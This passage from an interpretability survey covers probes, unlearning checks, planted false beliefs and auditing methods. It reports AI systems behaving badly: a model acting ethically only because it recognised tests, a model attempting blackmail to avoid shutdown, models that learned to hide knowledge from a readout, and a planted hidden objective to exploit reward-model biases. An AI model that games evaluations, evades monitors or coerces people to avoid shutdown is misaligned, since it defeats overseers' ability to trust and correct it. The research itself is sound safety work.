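Training can make an old probe wrong even if the feature is unchanged. Suppose the first number in an activation is 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones, and a probe labels a statement true if that number is above 2. Fine-tuning then lowers the number by 2 on all text, to 1 and −1. The old probe now labels everything false, although the gap is as wide as before. Raising the number by 2 instead would make the probe label everything true, which a team could mistake for a stronger feature. Fine-tuning can also move the distinction to a direction that the old probe does not read.

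Whether a probe needs refitting depends on which weights changed. An activation at layer 20 depends only on the weights up to that layer, so a probe there needs refitting if training changed any of them. If training changed only later layers, the probe's reading is still correct, but those layers may now use the information differently. The J-lens needs refitting in both cases because its matrix describes what the later layers do. Song and colleagues refitted theirs after unlearning. A probe that reads a frozen copy of the original model, like those that Prasad and colleagues used for rewards, doesn't need refitting.

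The examples used to refit the probe should be unrelated to the change. If they include a planted fact, the probe can learn to detect that fact instead of truth in general.

In unlearning, researchers can't always keep the examples separate. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) examined classifiers trained to forget certain classes. New linear probes on the hidden layers could still recognise those classes, because unlearning had mainly changed the final layer. But a new probe learns about a class from its own labelled examples, and general features may be enough to distinguish a class the network never saw. The probe's success is therefore evidence of leftover knowledge only if it does better than the same probe on a gold model. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) avoid probes by studying two-layer networks whose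 knowledge they can read directly from the weights.

### Reversal

If a new behaviour depends on a feature, ablating the feature should remove most of the behaviour and barely affect the control, as happened in one test of counterfactual reflection training. Researchers should also ablate the same number of unrelated directions of similar strength. If that has the same effect, the original ablation probably just damaged the model.

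Ablating only a few neurons can miss a feature that is spread across many. According to 新智元, Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove each of 15 of the 18 facts they tested. The model may also replace the lost answer with a plausible one. After the researchers intervened on the neurons behind the authorship of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez. A test that only checked for a Latin American writer's name would have recorded no effect.

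To test a claim that training removed an ability, researchers undo part of the internal change and see whether the ability returns. *Representational Inertia* (2026) describes how this test can mislead. Copying activations from the original model into the unlearned one restored the answers, but the copied activations may have brought the knowledge with them. A second test that used only the unlearned model recovered part of the lost performance, so some of the knowledge had remained. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) proposes a standard score for leftover knowledge, because most earlier internal tests did not produce scores that could be compared across sets of forgotten material.

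### Damage to other abilities

A method can make a model forget facts by damaging it in general, so a common safeguard is to measure the loss on ordinary text. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) reports that loss on Wikipedia text rose by only 0.1% after Llama 3.1 8B unlearned hazardous facts. It also reports accuracy on those facts after attempts to recover them, which fell 80 times as far as with the best competing method for biology and 30 times as far for cybersecurity. Reporting both results is good practice because either is easy to achieve alone. The ratios are harder to interpret because a small drop from the competing method makes them large.

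An average over ordinary text can hide losses in related subjects, which data filtering can also cause. A model trained to forget attacks on computer systems should therefore be tested on how to defend them. The test's format also matters, because Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. The control model should get the same amount of training on neutral material, so that the ordinary effects of fine-tuning aren't attributed to the method.

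### Further training

An added feature fails this check if unrelated training removes its effect, as happened to the models trained on documents about compassion for animals. A removal fails if the knowledge comes back faster than a new model could learn it. Hu, Fu and colleagues found in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025) that a small amount of loosely related training can reverse unlearning. In a 2024 experiment cited by 新智元, Deeb and Roger gave models further training after unlearning, then tested them on facts that this training neither contained nor implied. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

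The control must receive the same further training, because that training can also teach a model something new. Song and colleagues trained the gold model in the same way and subtracted its gains. They counted an answer as revived if its overlap with the reference answer rose from below half of the original model's score to at least half. If 40% of answers revive in the unlearned model and 10% in the gold model, the excess is 30 percentage points, and only that excess suggests hidden knowledge.

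Models with higher J-lens scores before this training tended to recover faster and more fully, although the score could not predict which facts would return. When the group then trained models directly to lower the score, it fell, but more knowledge came back afterwards than without this step. The models had learned to retain knowledge without the readout detecting it, much as Cundy and Gleave's models learned to evade a lie detector.

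### Other seeds

The random seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights. A difference that appears in one pair of models and vanishes in the next is noise, so both the trained model and its control need several runs with different seeds. Researchers skip this check most often, usually because of the expense. Song and colleagues' survey suggests that skipping it is risky, since models made with the same unlearning method varied widely in how much access they kept.

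When researchers repeat only the fine-tuning, all the runs start from the same base model and inherit its features. Five consistent results therefore show only that the method works on that base model, and another might represent the concept differently.

### Planted beliefs

Researchers who add knowledge to a model have had to check whether it has absorbed a fact or only repeats it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts, mostly one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, and compared three methods of doing so. The first was a system prompt, the most convincing of 20 candidates, and the second edited specific weights. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trained the model on 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a tag at the start of each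 synthetic document, the model tended to bring up the fact in answers to unrelated questions, so it would fail the check for damage.

The researchers tested behaviour with practical tasks as well as questions about the fact. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find the error in a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

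After edits to specific weights, models generally did not apply the new knowledge elsewhere. Prompted models did, but often gave it up under pressure. Models trained on documents applied most of the facts and defended them. In tests on six facts with the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

To check the edited model internally, the researchers fitted truth probes to it using 200 general-knowledge questions unrelated to the planted facts. The probes usually classified the planted fact as true and the real one as false, both in prompted models and in models trained on documents. But the effects of prompting collapsed when the models were challenged, so the probes alone would have made prompting look more effective than it was.

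A stricter test planted 20 false and 20 true facts together in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers looked for any direction that separated false statements from true ones and still worked on a fact left out of the probe's training. The planted true facts were the matched control, because a probe that only recognised synthetic documents would have got them wrong.

| Kind of false fact | Example | After training on documents | Strict probe |
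|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held | Missed all of them |
| Earlier event | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Detected |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fragile | Detected |

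Training therefore worked best for plausible facts. It changed less than the result for the most recent events suggests, because the untrained model already favoured many of the false versions. The model trained on the gravity claim used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that made the claim. Each type of question, used alone, would have led to a different conclusion about whether the model had accepted the claim.

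Detection by the strict probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim. The researchers examined one such probe with a sparse autoencoder and found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have been responding to their style.

In a later study, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained a model on documents with the relevant fact stated in the system prompt, so that a prompt could then set what the model believed. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the beliefs were less robust to repeated challenge than those in 25 models each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

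### A worked verdict

In a hypothetical example, a team fine-tunes an assistant on 5,000 conversations and claims that this strengthened a feature for "I don't know this", making the model admit ignorance more often. The matched control is a model trained on the same questions with ordinary answers. The numbers below are invented, and the first five rows are averages over five runs of each model.

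| Check | Control | Trained model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits ignorance on unanswerable questions about new subjects | 24% | 61% | Pass |
| Feature strength on unanswerable minus answerable questions, from a refitted probe (standard deviations) | 0.8 | 1.5 | Pass |
| Admits ignorance after ablation of the feature | 23% | 40% | Partial |
| Correct written solutions to mathematical problems | 70% | 64% | Fail |
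| Admits ignorance after training on 2,000 unrelated conversations | 23% | 45% | Partial |
| Gap on the first check in each of the five pairs of runs | – | 29 to 44 points | Pass |

Ablation narrows the gap between the models from 37 points to 17, so the feature accounts for about

(37 − 17) / 37 ≈ 54%

of the gain. Ablating an unrelated direction of similar strength leaves a gap of 36 points, so general damage doesn't explain the drop. After further training, 22 of the 37 points remain, or about 59%.

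The team can claim that its training reliably makes this base model admit ignorance more often, and that roughly half of the effect depends on the stronger feature. The rest may come from a learned habit of phrasing or from related features that the probe doesn't detect. The drop in the model's mathematics score is a reason not to release it yet. The team should check whether the model now gives up on problems it could solve, and whether ablating the feature restores the score. If ablation does restore it, the stronger feature is causing the damage, and the training data need more hard questions that the model can answer.

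## How far work on features explains behaviour

A change to a feature can pass all six checks without showing why the model behaves as it does. People use "understanding" to mean three different things: controlling what a model does, explaining why it did something in a past case, and predicting what it will do on inputs nobody has tried. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, a steering vector can make a model cheerful even if nobody knows how later layers use it, and a convincing explanation of one bad answer may not predict how the model responds to the next prompt.

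### Control with little understanding

On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for being in an evaluation, the rate rose to about 8%. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) point out that the vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, that sparse autoencoders did no better, and that the researchers had a very incomplete picture of what was happening inside the model. They also note that an edit can change behaviour through side effects, so a rise in misalignment doesn't prove that the model had been reacting to the tests.

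*Verbalizable Representations* describes a related experiment in which Sonnet 4.5, placed in a fictional office, read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Before the model had written anything, the J-lens listed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then ablated the vectors for 28 words and word fragments related to testing and fiction. With these ablated, the model called the scenario a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none.

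This partly explains the original good behaviour, since recognising the test was one of its causes. It had other causes too, because the edited model still declined in 93% of runs, usually on ethical grounds. Researchers found the 7% rate by running the edited model rather than predicting it from the model's activations, and the result doesn't indicate how often the unedited model would attempt blackmail in a real office.

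### Explaining one case

Explanations of past behaviour are most convincing when they lead to something researchers can check independently. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the model's activations with a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in prose. In the Russian case, the descriptions suggested the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, well before the prompt mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They found the same pattern in five conversations, each with a different language. The descriptions named the language the model was about to switch to, and hardly ever named any other foreign language.

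The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. The descriptions had therefore led to a correct guess about something outside the model, which is much better evidence than a plausible explanation alone. To show that those examples caused the behaviour, the researchers would also need to train a model without them.

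A second case shows how easily a readout can suggest the wrong explanation. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Some descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool. Others referred to deception, which might suggest a plan to mislead the user, but these appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer.

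The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each dictionary feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active since the model read the question, had contributed more to the output than a feature for numbers ending in 92, which came from the tool's result. The model had apparently relied on its own earlier answer and detected the discrepancy only as it wrote.

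Some explanations hold only in a narrow setting. In another experiment, a system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers edited a description of its activations to say that even numbers brought a penalty, and converted the edit into a steering vector. With this vector applied, the model gave odd numbers more often. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and on how the researchers sampled the answers, and it did not seem to reproduce on the public version of the model. Knowing that the model represented the reward would not have been enough to predict its answers under slightly different conditions.

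### Predicting new cases

The best predictions so far come from small circuits. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from a bracket-counting circuit that their model would close some nested lists too early. OpenAI also used a toxic persona feature to identify which fine-tuned models would misbehave, but had to measure the feature in each model after training.

Nanda and colleagues suggest that any project about understanding should make a falsifiable prediction and test it. One of their examples is the claim that a single direction controls refusals. If it does, ablating that direction should make a model comply with harmful requests. This prediction was correct, but the result doesn't show which requests the unedited model will refuse, which a developer needs to know before release.

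The same team found that a classifier built from a few sparse autoencoder features mostly did not work better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar kinds of text. They had expected it to, because its parts were easier to interpret. The interpretability of a classifier's parts was therefore a poor guide to when the classifier would work.

### What the methods leave out

Nanda and colleagues see no sign that the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders will go away, and natural language autoencoders leave about 20 to 40% of the variance unexplained. It is hard to say how much behaviour these methods miss. For example, if an activation consists of two independent numbers with variances of 9 and 1, a dictionary that reconstructs the first perfectly but misses the second explains 90% of the variance. But if whether the model refuses a request depends only on how later layers use the second number,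 the dictionary explains nothing about refusals. Conversely, the J-space accounts for a small share of the variance but has a large effect.

Some features are also not single directions. In 2024, Engels and colleagues reported that language models represent the days of the week, and the months of the year, as points on a circle. For the days, a simple version of this is

day k = (cos(360° · k / 7), sin(360° · k / 7))

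with Monday as day 0. Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). A probe along Monday's direction reads 1 for Monday but 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so it can't tell those two apart. Steering has a similar problem. Adding Monday's direction to Monday's own point gives (2, 0), which is off the circle and represents no day at all. To move every day forward by two, a researcher would have to rotate the points by about 103°, and no fixed vector can do that.

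A dictionary could give each day of the week its own entry and reconstruct all seven points accurately, but the list of entries would not show that the days form a circle or that counting forward is a rotation. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a 2025 study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, reports similar geometric structure in a counting task. To break lines of text at the right width, a model must track how many characters it has written, and it represents this count along a curve.

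The J-lens misses this count during ordinary writing. *Verbalizable Representations* tested the same ability on 11 passages with lines of a fixed width. When the model continued one passage, it broke the line in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. The researchers swapped the vectors representing numbers in the forties with those representing numbers in the sixties, and the line break didn't move. When they asked for the length of the line instead, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

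The model therefore used the count in both tasks, but the count entered the J-space only for the questions. The researchers propose that a model generally uses the J-space when it has to pass a result to whatever operation the prompt calls for, and bypasses it for well-practised tasks. They chose tasks where this distinction was clear, and can't predict whether a given task will use the J-space. The bypass matters for safety because a model that has practised a harmful behaviour often enough might carry it out without any sign in the readout.

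Better lenses may close part of the gap. The J++ lens, which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2026 presents as preliminary work, sorts activations into clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each and largely discards the clusters that give poor readouts. It shows hidden steps of reasoning more reliably than the original lens. But it is still one linear map per layer, and it still produces a list of words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", which doesn't show how they are related.

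Prose descriptions can express such relations, but they can also contain made-up ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't determine which part of an activation led to a given statement. The language model that writes the description may also be unable to put some information into words. A model with a backdoor, for example, might not be able to describe its trigger, even if other methods can detect it.

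### What audits have achieved

Despite these gaps, reading activations has helped auditors find faults that were hard to find otherwise. The main test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden objective described earlier, which was to cater to biases in the systems that score its answers. Its developers had planted the objective with invented documents about a University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 such biases, including a liking for chocolate in recipes. They then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases.

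Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the auditor and could talk to the model and use tools. It succeeded if it established in its report that the model knew it was exploiting biases in the scoring systems. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12 to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Those without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the auditor asked for a recipe, read the model's activations during the reply, and found a description of the chocolate in the recipe as an instance of a known bias.

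This is an explanation in the full sense, because it accounts for dozens of separate oddities with one motive. It also gives reason to predict that the model will exploit the five biases left out of its training, which a list of its odd habits would not.

The result has clear limits. At least 85% of the audits failed, and Anthropic calls the setup a toy model of misalignment. The autoencoder's training text did not include the invented documents, but it started as a copy of the faulty model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from them. Using the autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that auditors found. When auditors could search the pre-training data, they often found the invented documents almost immediately with a query such as "reward model", and the autoencoder gave them no advantage. The autoencoder is therefore most useful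 when the data behind a fault are missing, very rare or hard to recognise.

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same general text didn't reliably help. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of a biased scoring system.

The J-lens gave a simpler sign of the same kind of hidden objective when "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts on unrelated prompts. But the researchers already knew which words to look for. Most of the other words in the readouts were ordinary, such as "assistant" and "chat", and an auditor with no suspicions would have had to notice two relevant words in a list of 25. This makes the lens more useful for screening many models for a known kind of fault than for discovering an unknown one.

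Readouts have also changed how developers interpret their own tests. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's autoencoder indicated that Claude recognised an evaluation on 26% of problems, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. In a test of destructive actions during coding, the figure was 16%, although the model never mentioned being tested. These percentages aren't calibrated, and in the blackmail test the autoencoder detected recognition less often than the model stated it, apparently because the researchers had read only 50 tokens from each long reply.

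### Google DeepMind: start from a measurable problem

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Nanda and colleagues now choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task on current models that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes and steering. They develop new methods only when these fail.

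One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which they spent much of 2024 working on. They improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, but couldn't tell what a smaller error was useful for. They learned more from practical tasks, where the autoencoders often did poorly, including on unlearning and on unfamiliar text. The team still considers the method powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but recommends building a dataset instead when researchers already know what they want to study.

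Current models also act over many steps and call outside tools, which makes their computations much harder to trace than a single prediction. When a researcher removes one component of a network, others can compensate, which makes ablation results hard to interpret. Nanda has told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. His team takes a milder position in writing. It treats full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and wants to judge it by its results on tasks.

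One commenter on the post objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could not have said beforehand how their theories would change the world. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that work on a model's internals takes a lot of resources but has to compete with methods that ignore them. Projects then survive by outperforming those methods, whether or not they produce understanding. It argues that natural language autoencoders fail on both counts, because nobody can trace a description to its source in the activation, and the thoughts in a description meant for monitoring may be made up.

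The criticism of the descriptions is fair, but the audits show that an unreliable description can still lead to a correct and checkable answer. Nanda and colleagues can also partly answer the broader objection, because a measurable task, such as finding a planted goal, can itself be about understanding. Their position would be stronger if probes, steering and prompting kept matching more detailed methods on tasks like these, and weaker if detailed knowledge of a network's mechanisms solved a safety problem that the simple methods had failed to solve.

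### Anthropic: help with current safety work

Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on breaking networks into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research on how models think and generalise.

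One reason to study features is that developers may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that models have caused real incidents, including attacks on people's computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was responding to when it acted, and its outputs may not reveal this.

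According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text has been easier. Anthropic runs monitors in production that are based on tools of this kind, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The most direct evidence for monitoring activations would be a record of real incidents that the monitors caught and that systems reading only outputs and written reasoning missed. It would also have to include false alarms, since a monitor that flags everything catches every incident. A serious incident in which the monitors detected nothing unusual in the activations would count against relying on them, especially if the model had repeatedly produced the behaviour during training.

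### Goodfire: full understanding may be nearer

Cammarata argues that if networks were never as tangled as researchers believed, the field's poor results came from studying approximations of networks whose own neurons were readable all along. In that case, researchers could trace the neurons and their connections without untangling them first, and have AI agents test explanations on a large scale.

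Cammarata supports this with an improved version of the image model InceptionV1, the first non-trivial network that Cammarata claims to mostly understand. Versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes were broadly readable. The smaller ones used coarser concepts rather than mixing unrelated ones. For example, they used a single neuron for many kinds of car. Cammarata also reports similar findings in language models with up to trillions of parameters, and presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis.

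A complete list of neuron activations has no reconstruction error, one of the gaps described above, because neurons are part of the network. But a person or an agent still might not be able to predict the model's behaviour from the neurons' labels. By inneratom-ai's counts, a large model can need hundreds of thousands of neurons per token, and small errors in that many labels could add up. A behaviour may also depend on a relation among many neurons, such as a circle or a curve, that no single label describes.

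Tigges and colleagues showed that descriptions could substitute fairly well for individual neurons. A stronger test would replace thousands of neurons at once with simulations based on their descriptions and check whether the model behaved the same way, including on unfamiliar prompts. In another test, agents would use a model's neurons and connections to predict its mistakes on new kinds of task, and compete with agents that had seen only its past answers. If the first group won clearly, and its lead grew as it described more of the network, Goodfire's optimism would be well founded. If the two groups did equally well, the descriptions could be accurate but add little to what we can learn from the model's behaviour.
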